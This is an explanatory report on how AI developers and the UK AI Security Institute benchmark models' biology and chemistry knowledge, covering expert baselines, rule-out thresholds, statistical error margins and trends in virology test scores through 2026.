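# Tracking AI capability in biology and chemistry with repeated tests, and using the trend to set safety thresholds

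## The tests, the human baselines and the idea of a threshold

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test their new models for knowledge of biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run similar tests. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Because each model gets the same questions, evaluators can track scores over time, and developers and governments use the trend to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The usual label for the subject is CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, which describes both the weapons and their risks. The best-known public benchmarks mostly cover biology, with some chemistry.

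The worry is that AI models could pass dangerous skills to people without training. Advanced virology takes years of supervised laboratory work to learn, so few people are able to misuse it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argues that the danger depends on how many people have the skills, whether any of them intend harm and how bad the harm could be, so a model that passes the skills to hundreds of millions of users raises the danger even if nobody's intentions change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, includes a sample threat model, meaning an account of who might do harm and how. It describes a small group with no more than undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. A model that gave this group doctoral-level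 advice in accessible language would lower that barrier. The weak point in the argument is whether models really pass on the skill, and the tests try to check the part of that question that can be covered by written questions.

McCaslin and colleagues list several places where developers have committed to this testing: the companies' own frontier safety policies (published documents that state when a model needs stronger safeguards), voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers usually publish the results in a model report, also called a system card, alongside the model. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the reports of eight developers and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.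 The rest included trials with human participants and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model. Ho and Berg point out that only benchmarks allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies, which is why any trend has to rely on them.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

A public benchmark made of real weapons instructions would give those instructions to anyone who downloaded it. Test writers therefore use proxy questions that are safe to publish and that they expect a model to answer about as well as the dangerous ones. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) looked for knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of hazardous knowledge. Precursor knowledge comes earlier on the same path, neighbouring knowledge concerns a similar but less dangerous topic, and a component is one of several pieces that are needed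 together.

Meta took a different approach in a private test described in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Outside experts picked 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones and wrote detailed laboratory protocols for them. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions about 60 protocols, including variants. It relies heavily on the plausible assumption that a model that can find the missing step in a protocol for a harmless organism can do the same for a related harmful one.

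Li and colleagues checked whether their public biology questions were a good proxy for more sensitive ones. While writing the questions, they had removed 122 as too sensitive to publish and kept these as a private set. They ran two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets, before and after applying a technique meant to erase hazardous knowledge. At each stage, each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets. Accuracy on the public questions therefore seems to track accuracy on the more sensitive ones, at least in biology and for two fairly small models. However, the check did not measure practical skill, since both sets consist of multiple-choice questions from the same team.

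### Three public benchmarks

Ho and Berg found three public benchmarks in use more often than any others: WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 1,273 biology questions, 408 chemistry questions and a cybersecurity section. Each question has four options and one right answer, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants used threat models to lay out the stages of developing a biological or chemical weapon, then wrote questions that someone doing this might run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question gave away sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the publication against US export controls. The whole set, including cybersecurity, cost over $200,000 to develop.

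In the original paper, Li and colleagues gave the model each question with no worked examples and counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability of being its next word as its answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that letter is right. This design suits the benchmark's second purpose, which was to give researchers a target when they make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but it measures practical skill less well. Ho and Berg compare many of the questions to a science quiz and suggest the unlearning purpose as a possible reason.

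LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, came out in 2024 from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco that builds AI tools for science. Its makers wanted to know whether a model could be useful to a working biologist, and danger was not their subject. Safety evaluators borrow four parts of it:

- ProtocolQA takes published laboratory protocols and introduces an error, by changing a step or leaving one out. The question describes a bad result, and the model must choose the correction that would fix it. Meta ran a set of 82 questions.
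- SeqQA covers 15 kinds of routine task on DNA and other biological sequences, such as those that come up in copying a stretch of DNA.
- Cloning Scenarios presents situations from real projects in molecular cloning, the work of cutting and joining DNA, and has questions on how to plan the experiment or interpret it.
- FigQA shows the model a figure from a scientific paper as an image, with a question that needs a careful reading of it.

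All four use multiple choice, and the score is again the share of right answers. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor by several of the same people, acknowledges the concessions made in the original. The original used multiple choice because it made grading easier. It included DNA sequences in the question because the models of the time could not fetch them from a database or open a file. It also provided the figure by itself, whereas a researcher would have to find it in a paper first.

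Ho and Berg have a more basic objection to ProtocolQA as a safety test. Its errors are artificial, and it is unclear how closely they resemble the mistakes people make in the lab. A person with bad intentions could also look up the correct published protocol. McCaslin and colleagues note that when testing its o3 model, OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA with open-ended answers to make it harder. Two ProtocolQA scores may therefore come from different versions of the test.

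The third benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), came out in 2025. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety designed it for this kind of risk assessment. It is meant to measure troubleshooting. The questions describe experiments with viruses that have gone wrong, often with a picture of the problem, and the model must work out why or what to do next. This takes what is usually called tacit knowledge. Virologists learn much of it from colleagues and from their own failures, and little of it is in textbooks.

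SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the team recruited virologists to write the questions, many of them at a scientific conference. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Sixty-eight experts sent in more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. People outside the field tried to answer the questions with a web search, and the team removed any question they got right. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. The test excludes general cell and molecular biology, as well as a small amount of virology that the team judged too hazardous.

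In the version of VCT that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it marks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the other two tests, mainly because it tests tacit knowledge that would matter in work with animal viruses. SecureBio cautions that the techniques in the test are standard ones that laboratories use every day for good purposes, and that the score does not measure hazard as such.

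### What the experts scored

A model's score means little on its own, so evaluators usually compare it with an expert baseline, the score that qualified people reach on the same questions under stated conditions. AI Frontiers gives expert baselines of about 60% on WMDP and 79% on ProtocolQA. On VCT, virologists averaged 22.1%.

Most of the gap between virologists' scores on the VCT and biologists' scores on protocol questions may well come from the scoring. Someone who guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. On a VCT question, every statement must be marked correctly. There are 16 ways to mark four statements and 1,024 ways to mark ten, so random marking rarely succeeds. This scoring also lowers the scores of people who know the subject. If a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and the judgements are assumed to be independent, she gets full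 marks on a seven-statement question with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

Meta's results show a similar pattern. One of its private biology tests has 200 questions with a single right answer and 100 with several. The four models Meta tested scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the first group and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the second. The two groups contain different questions, so format doesn't explain the whole drop, but the drop is large in all four models.

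The three baselines were also collected under different conditions, with different amounts of public detail about them. VCT's conditions are the clearest. Each virologist had internet access and answered questions matched to their declared specialties, excluding any they had written or reviewed. This makes the comparison demanding, because the model is measured against people working in their own specialties. Besides comparing a model with the average virologist, evaluators can score it on the same questions each virologist answered and report the share of virologists it outperforms.

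The WMDP and ProtocolQA figures come with less detail about the human baselines. AI Frontiers does not report how many experts took part, how long they had or what they could look up. Ho and Berg take their human baseline for WMDP biology from a 2025 paper by Dev and colleagues, and the one for ProtocolQA from the original LAB-Bench paper. Laurent and colleagues note that the original paper attached caveats to its human results for Cloning Scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues want model reports to state who the human participants were, how the evaluators recruited them and drew out their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. These details matter because "better than experts" could mean better than specialists with a search engine or better than graduate students without one.

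Even a well-documented baseline can be slightly mismatched with the questions a model is given. Meta tested its models only on VCT's 101 text questions but compared them with an expert score of 22%, which appears to be the rounded 22.1% for the whole test, including image questions. The Beam report uses a revised VCT with 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only part. The two expert scores are close, so the mismatch makes little difference here.

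A deeper problem is that the right answer to a VCT question is whatever a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio reads the low human scores as a sign that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying the consensus of their field, while models, which were trained on the writings of many experts, are surprisingly good at it. That ability is useful, since a struggling beginner would want the consensus answer, but it is narrower than being a better virologist. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

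### Uplift, thresholds and what a score can rule out

An expert baseline compares a model with a person, but the danger comes from what people can do with a model's help. Uplift is the gain in a person's success at a task from using an AI model, compared with using other resources such as the internet alone. If 10 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and 15 of 100 complete it with both the internet and a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants, who are often assigned to the two groups at random. A benchmark has no such participants, so it cannot measure uplift directly, but it does measure something that uplift probably depends on.

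A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or other action. Policies tend to define it by its consequences in the world. One of Meta's thresholds, for example, concerns the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. No benchmark measures such consequences directly, so evaluators have to choose a cut-off on each test, say 60%, and argue that a model scoring below it is below the threshold, or that a model scoring above it might be above the threshold. Much of the disagreement over these tests is about that argument.

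A low score on a written test is much stronger evidence that someone lacks a skill than a high score is that they have it. For example, a student who badly fails a flight school's written exam on weather, instruments and radio procedure is not ready to fly passengers, because a pilot needs that knowledge, but a student who passes may never have touched the controls. In AI evaluation, this kind of test is called a rule-out test. A low score is taken to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, while a high score leaves the question open. In a rule-in test, a high score is taken as positive evidence of the dangerous capability. The equivalent for the student pilot would be a supervised flight.

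Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks the capability of concern, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or higher would be only minor evidence that the model has the capability, so more tests would be needed.

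A fail on such a test is stronger evidence than a pass. For example, a model might have even odds of being dangerous before the test. If 95% of models able to give dangerous help would pass, and 70% of models unable to give it would pass too because the questions are easy, then failing lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 14% (0.05 divided by the sum of 0.05 and 0.30). Passing raises it only to about 58% (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.70). These numbers are made up, but the same pattern holds for any test that nearly all dangerous models and most harmless ones would pass.

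A low score can rule out a danger only if the skill tested is necessary for the harm, the score reflects the model's best effort, and the test covers enough of the routes to harm. A model that declines to answer, or that evaluators prompt badly, can score low even when it could answer many of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues criticise earlier private evaluations for examining only a handful of specific routes to harm, because a low score on those gave no assurance about the others.

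VCT provides the strongest benchmark evidence that a model poses a biological risk, but writers disagree on how strong that evidence is. AI Frontiers treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability and says that publicly available models already raise biological risk by orders of magnitude, which is a large inference to draw from written answers. Ho and Berg think that beating experts on such a difficult test lends special credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs. But they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions at all, and they call high scores on the benchmarks in general "highly ambiguous". Their caution seems more justified, since nobody in the test had to carry out an experiment.

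Evaluators also disagree about where to set the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues set theirs at the level of a science undergraduate, and they want evaluators to fix it before the test so that nobody can move it after seeing the score. AI Frontiers objects that some companies have set the threshold for concern so high that a human virologist would fall below it, despite clearly having the skills to do serious harm. The objection has merit because a model can trail specialists and still know far more than the beginner using it, and the sample threat model is about uplift to beginners.

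## How repeated scores are turned into a trend

An evaluator can compare a single score with a cut-off or with experts' scores, but a trend needs a series of scores in which only the model changes. Evaluators therefore first fix the questions and the settings: the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the amount of reasoning it may do and the method of grading. If the questions change, the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. For example, scores on OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA can't be added to a series of multiple-choice scores, and scores on the revised VCT strictly shouldn't be put in the same series as scores on the original.

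Next, the evaluators run each model several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. They plot each model's average score against its release date and draw a line showing the best score so far. The line steps up when a new model beats the record and otherwise stays flat.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contains charts of this kind for models released between 2022 and October 2025. Each model usually attempted each task 10 times. SecureBio keeps a public dashboard of its own results and tests every model with the same pipeline and configuration.

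AISI plots each model at its first release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later, updated version. The chart therefore places those improved versions too early, which AISI acknowledges may make progress look slower than it was. The line through the best scores is also biased slightly upward, because a lucky high score raises it and a later low score can't bring it back down. The line is still suitable for setting safety thresholds, since someone looking for help with a weapon can choose the most capable model available.

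### Accuracy, relative scores and percentiles

Raw accuracy is the simplest measure to plot, but 50% on VCT means something very different from 50% on WMDP because the two tests award credit so differently.

AISI deals with this by expressing scores relative to experts. It has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. A relative score is the model's score divided by the expert baseline, minus one, so zero means the model matches the experts. In biology, models went from −0.4 in 2022 to +0.6 in 2025, which corresponds to a rise from about 23% to about 61% of questions correct.

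The +0.6 is a relative lead of 60%, not a lead of 60 percentage points, which would put the model at 98%. Another AISI result rules out the percentage-point reading. On troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher. Multiplying 44% by 1.9 gives about 84%, but adding 90 points would give a score above 100%, which is impossible.

A relative score also depends heavily on the baseline. A model that answered 61% of questions correctly would score +0.6 against the biology baseline but only about +0.27 against the chemistry baseline. A perfect score would be +1.6 in biology and +1.1 in chemistry, so two lines on the same chart have different maximums. Any error in the human baseline also affects the relative score. If a better sample of biologists had scored 42%, the same model would have scored +0.45 in biology.

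The third option is a percentile, the share of experts the model outscores. Unlike an average, it reflects how widely experts' scores vary. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored in the 100th percentile on VCT, meaning it outscored every expert who had taken the test.

A model's percentile among experts can be based on few answers, because experts often answer only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert but one on World Class Bio, SecureBio's 96-question test of very rare specialist knowledge, and that expert had answered only two questions. Because experts answer different questions, ranking models by percentile can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. In VCT's first published results, OpenAI's o1 had 35.4% accuracy and outscored 89% of virologists, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 37.6% and outscored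 81%.

A percentile series also goes flat once a model outscores everyone it is compared with, however much later models improve. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists measuring models that exceed all human experts as one of the field's most pressing unsolved problems. Raw accuracy is therefore the better basis for a long series, and the other two measures help readers interpret individual points on it.

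### How much of a change is noise

Suppose one model scores 52% on VCT and its successor scores 55%. The second may be better, or the questions may happen to suit it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the writers could have used. The score on the whole pool is what matters, and the score on the sample is an estimate of it. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

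√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate.

For a score of 52% on VCT's 322 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.2496. Dividing by 322 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.028, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of ±5.5 percentage points. The margin is ±4.3 points for a score of 73% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions and ±1.9 points for a score of 86% on its 1,273 biology questions. Halving the margin at a given score requires four times as many questions.

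SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, a margin about 18 times smaller than ±5.5 because the two margins measure different things. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, the variation when a model answers the same questions again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running the same 322 questions ten times gives a good estimate of prediction noise but almost no information about data noise. The ±0.3 margin is therefore right for predicting what GPT-5.5 would score on another round of the same test, but far too small for a claim about the model's ability in virology.

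Repeated runs reduce the total error somewhat. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from easy to hard for the model, two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The gain is smaller for a model that gets the same questions right every time. If SecureBio's ±0.3 is a standard error over ten runs, GPT-5.5 must have been very consistent, and the ten runs together would only narrow the margin from ±5.5 to about ±5.2.

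Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence, so AISI works out a success rate for each task first and then calculates the standard error across tasks. If ten runs of 322 questions were instead counted as 3,220 separate answers, the formula would give a margin of ±1.7 points, which is much too narrow.

The same problem arises when questions come in related groups. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. Meta's private test could also be affected, because its 400 questions cover only 60 protocols. In the extreme case, where a model gets all or none of the questions about each protocol right, the test would be only as informative as 60 questions, and its margin of error would be about 2.6 times as wide.

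Open-ended tests have a further source of error when another AI model grades the answers, as one does for AISI's troubleshooting questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators ignore the effects of their choice of grading model and prompt. In its applications, which concerned safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If biology grading behaves similarly, which would need to be checked, the true margins of error would be two to three times the published ones. Adding more questions would not fix this, because the same grader marks them all.

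None of these margins covers bias in the writers' choice of questions. VCT's questions, for example, reflect what its virologists had worked on and are not a random sample of the field.

### Comparing models on the same questions

The difference between two models' scores has a smaller margin of error than it would if the models answered different questions, because models in a series answer the same ones. If VCT contains an unusually hard batch of questions, every model's score falls, and much of that drop cancels out when evaluators subtract one score from another.

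For example, model A might get 168 of the 322 questions right and model B 152, a gap of 5.0 points. Someone who knows only the two totals has to combine two separate errors, which gives a margin of ±7.7 points on the gap, so it could easily be noise. But if the results for each question show that A alone is right on 30 questions, B alone is right on 14, and the models agree on the rest, only those 44 questions provide evidence about which model is better. The margin then shrinks to ±4.0 points, and the 5.0-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

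A paired comparison measures the difference between two models' results on each question. Miller shows that this gives a more precise estimate of the overall difference whenever the two models do well on roughly the same questions, which he expects even of unrelated models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to several models at once, which is closer to what a trend requires. However, outsiders can't do the calculation from published averages. They need each model's result on each question, or at least the correlation between the models' results, and Miller urges evaluators to publish these correlations.

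### Putting several tests on one scale

A line on a single test ends when models get close to the top, and a harder test then starts a new line from a low score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, joins such lines together in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model m a single number for its ability, C, and each benchmark b a number for its difficulty, D. They then assume that

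score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, a model with an ability of 1.6 would score 17%, and one with an ability of 2.65 would score 93%.

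Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer starts from rough guesses and adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlaps in which tests the models took make up for the missing scores. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium one and a hard one, the medium test links the two models and also links the easy test to the hard one. To keep these links strong, Ho and colleagues excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

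The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues fix the zero point and unit size by giving WinoGrande, an older reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an ability of 2.65. Only differences between these scores are meaningful, and the published index rescales the scores to make them easier to read.

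SecureBio uses the same methodology for its Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that the index combines several benchmarks relevant to biological risk, covering skills from troubleshooting laboratory work to writing code for laboratory machines. Scores on the index rise over time, although some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because they decline to answer risky questions.

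The biology index has one advantage over Epoch's, which is that SecureBio runs the tests itself under identical configurations, while Epoch also collects scores from outside sources that tested different models in different ways. But the biology index shares the method's weaknesses, some of which may matter more in a small field. Both indices use a model that closely resembles item response theory, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of individual questions. Ho and colleagues use only the average score on each benchmark, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. SecureBio modelled two of its other tests, on molecular biology and on human pathogens, after VCT, so an index that includes all three gives a lot of weight to one style of question.

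The assumption that one number can describe a model's ability works fairly well, although it is plainly false, as Ho and colleagues admit. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on that number explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average. The errors had a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. In biology, a model could similarly be strong at written troubleshooting and weak at designing DNA sequences, and a single index would hide the difference. Assessing a particular route to harm therefore still requires looking at the separate tests.

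### Why five points can be worth more than ten

The logistic curve also means that the same gain in ability adds fewer percentage points to a score near 0% or 100% than to one near 50%. If a score p equals σ(α(C − D)), then its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal α(C − D), so equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds.

Going from 45% to 55% raises the log-odds by 0.40, from −0.20 to +0.20. Going from 90% to 95% raises them by about 0.75, from 2.20 to 2.94. The second improvement is half as large in percentage points but nearly twice as large on the ability scale. It halves the model's errors, while the first removes fewer than a fifth of them. A chart of raw scores can therefore flatten out near the top while models keep improving at the same rate on the ability scale.

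Near the top, though, small errors in a score become large errors in log-odds. On a 322-question test, the 95% margin in log-odds is about ±0.22 at a score of 52% and ±0.50 at a score of 95%. Guessing also affects the calculation. On a test with four options per question, guessing alone scores about 25%, so the curve should run from 25% to 100%, with its midpoint at 62.5%. With that correction, the step from 90% to 95% is worth 0.77 and the step from 45% to 55% is worth 0.61, so the gap between them is much narrower on a test like WMDP than in the simple calculation.

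### What an extended line assumes

Progress on the ability scale has been close to a straight line. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The interval describes how precisely the past data determine the slope, and does not account for possible changes in the causes of progress. Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive for this reason, noting that growth in computing power could slow down or that AI systems could speed up AI research. When they tested the method on past data, a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The starting date also matters,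 since including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the slope from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year.

Extending a biology trend line also assumes that the tests will keep measuring the same skill as models improve, and that this skill will keep pace with the others in the index. Extending a straight line through raw scores is worse, because the line eventually passes 100%. AISI warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast", which is sensible because its charts only show the best results so far.

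### Changes in elicitation

A rising line may also reflect better testing. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance, and it tends to improve over the same years as the models do. When AISI refined one leading model's instructions and gave it more tools, the model's score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. If a chart plotted the two results as separate releases, the increase would look like progress between models. The improved set-up also needed about 13% as much text generation to reach a 25% success rate, so a fixed computing budget would not have kept the series comparable.

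The effect is probably smaller for written questions than for agentic tests, in which a model works through a multi-step task with software tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. SecureBio tested the model with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for agents. Without Codex, the model scored 68% on World Class Bio, the same as the headline figure.

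In the same report, SecureBio puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points above GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio had earlier reported 53.2% for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5. A different version of the model, different settings or a different treatment of unanswered questions could explain the discrepancy. The chart would show a gain of about 9 or 15 points between the two models, depending on which GPT-5.5 result is used.

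Fixed test settings allow a clean comparison between models, but they can understate what a new model can do if it was built to reason for longer or to use tools that the old settings don't allow. For safety decisions, the highest score a model can achieve matters more than a clean comparison, so OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort. It runs other safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting that users get. AISI says it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't retrain them for a task and doesn't give them as much computing effort as possible.

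The practical solution is to rerun an older model whenever the settings change. Suppose an old model scored 50% under the old settings and a new one scores 62% under better ones. If the old model scores 56% when retested under the better settings, then 6 of the 12 points came from the change in settings and 6 from the new model. SecureBio commits to disclosing the tools and settings behind each of its assessments, which at least lets readers see when a rerun is needed.

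## What repeated testing has found in biology and chemistry

On most written biology tests, the best AI models overtook PhD-level experts between early 2024 and mid-2025, and their scores have kept rising. Chemistry scores are rising too, but evaluators publish far fewer of them. Models do worse on open-ended questions about published protocols and on predicting the results of biological experiments, where OpenAI's newest model still falls short of the company's own reference levels.

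### The AI Security Institute's biology series

AISI has tested models since November 2023. Its private biology questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general biology. Experts answered an average of 38% correctly. Models improved from about 23% correct in 2022 to about 61% in 2025 (relative scores of −0.4 and +0.6), and first beat the experts at the beginning of 2024.

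The best raw score rose by about 15 percentage points before models caught up with the experts and by about 23 points afterwards. The series shows no sign that progress slowed at the expert level. There was no particular reason to expect a slowdown there, since the experts' average score of 38% left a lot of room for improvement.

The expert baseline may be too low. AISI gives four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example of professional experience equivalent to a PhD. Someone with that background may know little about laboratory techniques, which would lower the average expert score. If so, models overtook laboratory experts somewhat later than early 2024. The rise in the models' scores is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

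AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates the report to 18 December 2025, so the series includes no models from 2026.

AISI separately reports scores on the questions about troubleshooting laboratory work that has gone wrong. A model first outscored the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. The experts scored 44%, which was better than their score on the full set. The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, a larger lead than on the full set.

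These scores don't independently confirm the main series, because the questions come from the same set. The AI grading is also a concern, and AISI says checking the quality of its graders remains a significant focus. A grader that favours fluent, well-organised advice could widen the models' lead over experts who write short answers. This possibility is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

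Models took about a year longer to beat experts at troubleshooting from images. AISI wrote questions about problems a beginner would meet while following a protocol, such as recognising colonies in a petri dish or interpreting an instrument reading. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks. Models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory until mid-2025, when they beat the experts for the first time.

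In longer tasks, the model must write a complete laboratory protocol. AI graders mark it out of 10, and a mark below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected ones were feasible.

In 2025, models were better at answering questions than at completing whole tasks. They still could not design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the sequences they needed in online databases, but they failed at other steps, for example by joining the pieces in the wrong order.

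### Virology scores from 2025 to 2026

The VCT series is shorter than AISI's, but it names the models. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average of 22.1%. On questions in the virologists' own specialties, o3 outscored 94% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives the number of virologists as 36, so o3 outscored all but about two of them.

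The table shows scores on the full test, including the image questions. The scores for OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.6 Sol come from SecureBio, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra itself. The score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, and is less certain.

| Model | Release or test date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% |
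| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% |

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested by then. It was the second model to outscore every virologist, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Scores rose at every step, but not at a steady pace. They rose 8.4 points from o1 to o3 in about four months, then took a year to rise another 8.2 points, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The second gain is probably real, since it exceeds even the ±7.7-point margin for comparing two totals. The steps of about two points in mid-2026 are too small to distinguish from noise without each model's results on each question.

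GPT-6 Astra's score probably understates its knowledge. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. Astra's is 63.1%, which implies that it declined about 7% of the questions. If it had done as well on those as on the rest, it would have scored about 60%. SecureBio observed no refusals from GPT-5.5 on this test. Progress may therefore have sped up again by September 2026, or OpenAI's set-up may draw out better answers than SecureBio's. Results for both models from the same evaluator would help distinguish between these explanations.

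### Why some reported VCT scores reach 61%

Press reports have put the best models at 55% to 61% on VCT, above SecureBio's results of 52% to 54%. Astra's 55.8% is in line with the lower end of the reported range. The upper end matches the 61.0% listed for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking in LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a leaderboard page. The page is a weak source and lists only that model. It describes VCT as a text benchmark, so the score may come from the text-only questions.

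The release dates also fit this explanation. Grok 4.1 came out in late 2025, several months before GPT-5.5. If it had scored 61% on the full test, it would have beaten GPT-5.5 by nine points, and SecureBio would have been wrong to rank GPT-5.5 first unless it had never tested Grok 4.1.

Leaving out the images probably helps models more than it helps people. Virologists scored about the same on text questions as on the whole test, while in AISI's results models beat experts at written troubleshooting about a year before they did so with images. The original text-only part has 101 questions, so a score of 61% has a margin of error of about ±9.5 points. Even if the Grok score is accurate, it doesn't clearly show that the model is better than one scoring in the mid-50s.

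A more generous scoring rule is a less likely explanation. Suppose every question has seven statements and a model's judgements of them are independent. A model with full marks on 52% of questions would then judge about 91% of individual statements correctly, because 0.91⁷ is about 0.52. Giving credit for each correct judgement would raise its score to around 91%, far above 61%.

### SecureBio's other written tests

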